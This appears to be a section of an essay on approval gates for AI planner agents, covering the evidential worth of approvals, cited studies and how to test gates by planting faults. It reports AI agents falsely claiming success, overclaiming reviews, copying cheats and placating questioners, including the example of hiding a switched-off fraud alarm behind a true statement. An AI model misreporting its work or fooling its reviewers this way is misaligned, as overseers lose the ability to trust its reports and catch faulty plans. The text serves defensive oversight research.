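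Vaid's agents copied code from teammates and didn't have to persuade a questioner. The faulty test also failed all correct code, whereas a planner with a sound plan can usually pass an honest review. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat. The results are a reason to worry about what planners could learn from a record of approved answers, but they don't show how often a planner would placate a questioner. If planners could read that "the backup job has reported success every night" once won approval, they might reuse the sentence, but nobody seems to have tested this.

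### What an approval is worth

Even if no agent copies it, an approval may be weak evidence that a plan is sound. Suppose 60 out of 100 plans are sound, and a gate approves 90% of the sound plans and 80% of the faulty ones. It approves 54 sound plans and 32 faulty ones, so 63% of approved plans are sound, only slightly more than the 60% before any questioning. If the gate approves only 20% of the faulty plans, it approves 54 sound plans and 8 faulty ones, so 87% of approved plans are sound.

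As with a critic's objection, an approval's value as evidence depends on how much more often the gate approves sound plans than faulty ones. An approval multiplies the odds that a plan is sound by the ratio of those two rates, which is 1.125 for the weak gate and 4.5 for the strong one. As a planner gets better at placating its questioner, more faulty plans get through and the ratio falls. If this turned the strong gate into the weak one, approvals would rise from 62 to 86 even though the plans were no better.

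In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) measured these rates for a model that checked the work of simulated customer-service agents. The model read at most the last eight messages and couldn't open the company's database. On retail tasks, it rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 right ones. Of the results it didn't reject, 58% were right, compared with 40% of all results. On airline tasks, it rejected 25 of 41 wrong results but 7 of 17 right ones.

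The table applies these rates to the example in which 60% of plans are sound.

| Gate | Sound plans approved | Faulty plans approved | Approved plans that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak example | 90% | 80% | 63% |
| Strong example | 90% | 20% | 87% |
| Retail check | 83% | 39% | 76% |
| Airline check | 59% | 39% | 69% |

The retail check is good value because it costs less than a cent per task. But it ran after the agents had finished, so it couldn't undo a mistaken refund. The agents also had nothing to gain by fooling it, so a planner that needs approval to proceed might get more faulty work through than they did.

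### Who approves, and what the gate may read

These cases suggest that a questioner shouldn't be able to approve a plan alone, because the planner can try to persuade it. The questioner could still withhold approval, but letting a plan go ahead should also require a check that the planner can't influence by talking. In the database example, a program would have to confirm that a backup exists outside the old server, even if the planner had already persuaded the questioner.

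*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) provides some evidence for letting a reviewer overrule an agent only on grounds that a program can check. The agent had to choose, from seven policies, the one that performed best overall among those that met a fixed requirement. A reviewer running on the same model could replace the choice. In 96 tasks where the original choice was right, each of the two small open models tested replaced it with a worse one 85 times. Ali then let a replacement take effect only if a program confirmed that the original broke the requirement and the replacement met it. This kept all 96 right choices, and the reviewers corrected as many of the choices that broke the requirement as before.

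The stricter rule also blocks improvements to choices that are acceptable but not the best. In a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects, it lowered the share of such choices that ended up optimal by 51 percentage points for one model and 88 for the other. A program can't check everything about a plan, so a person, or a model that took no part in the discussion, would have to judge the rest.

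Where possible, the approver should read the results of checks rather than the planner's account of them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that customer-service agents falsely claimed success 44% to 52% of the time in settings where only the agent could act, and 3% of the time where an independent process could verify its actions. The settings may have differed in other ways, so verification may not explain the whole gap. Vaid's results are also a reason to hide past approvals, and the answers that won them, from the planner.

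### Planting known faults to test a gate

To judge how far to trust an approval, a developer needs to know how often the gate lets faulty plans through. The simplest way to measure this is to plant faults in test copies of real plans or files, tell the planner to get the plans approved, and count how often it succeeds.

The best faults to plant are ones a planner can hide with a true statement. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) uses planted defects to test whether agents that report a full review actually did one. In one file, a fraud alarm's response is configured but switched off. A planner could truthfully tell a questioner that the response is configured, and only a further question would reveal that it will never run.

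The questioner must also have a fair chance of finding the fault. *SSCBench* (2026) records whether evidence against a planted fault reached an agent before the agent relied on it. For a question-only gate, at least one possible question should lead an honest planner to the fault. If no question could, an approval isn't evidence that the planner placated the questioner, because the fault was out of reach.

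The test also needs sound plans, to show how often the gate rejects them. *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (2026) included 15 batches of unaltered data, some of which looked suspicious but were valid. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) tested three automatic checks on 30 planted faults and 25 sound cases, and the checks classified all 55 correctly. But each fault belonged to a category that one of the checks was built to catch, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the checks would handle unanticipated faults.

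Thirty faulty plans are enough to identify a very bad gate, but too few to measure a good one precisely. If a gate approves 6 of the 30, its true approval rate for faulty plans could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 37%. At those rates, between 78% and 93% of the approved plans in the earlier example would be sound.

To measure placation separately from missed faults, the developer has to read the discussions. Suppose the questioner asks about 30 of 50 planted faults. The planner repairs 14 of these, and the questioner approves 12 of the remaining 16 plans with the fault still in place. The placation rate is then 12 out of 30, or 40%. The 20 faults the questioner never asked about are a separate problem, which better questions might solve. If the number of missed faults rose from 20 to 35 after the questioner had worked with the same planner for months, that would be a sign of capture.
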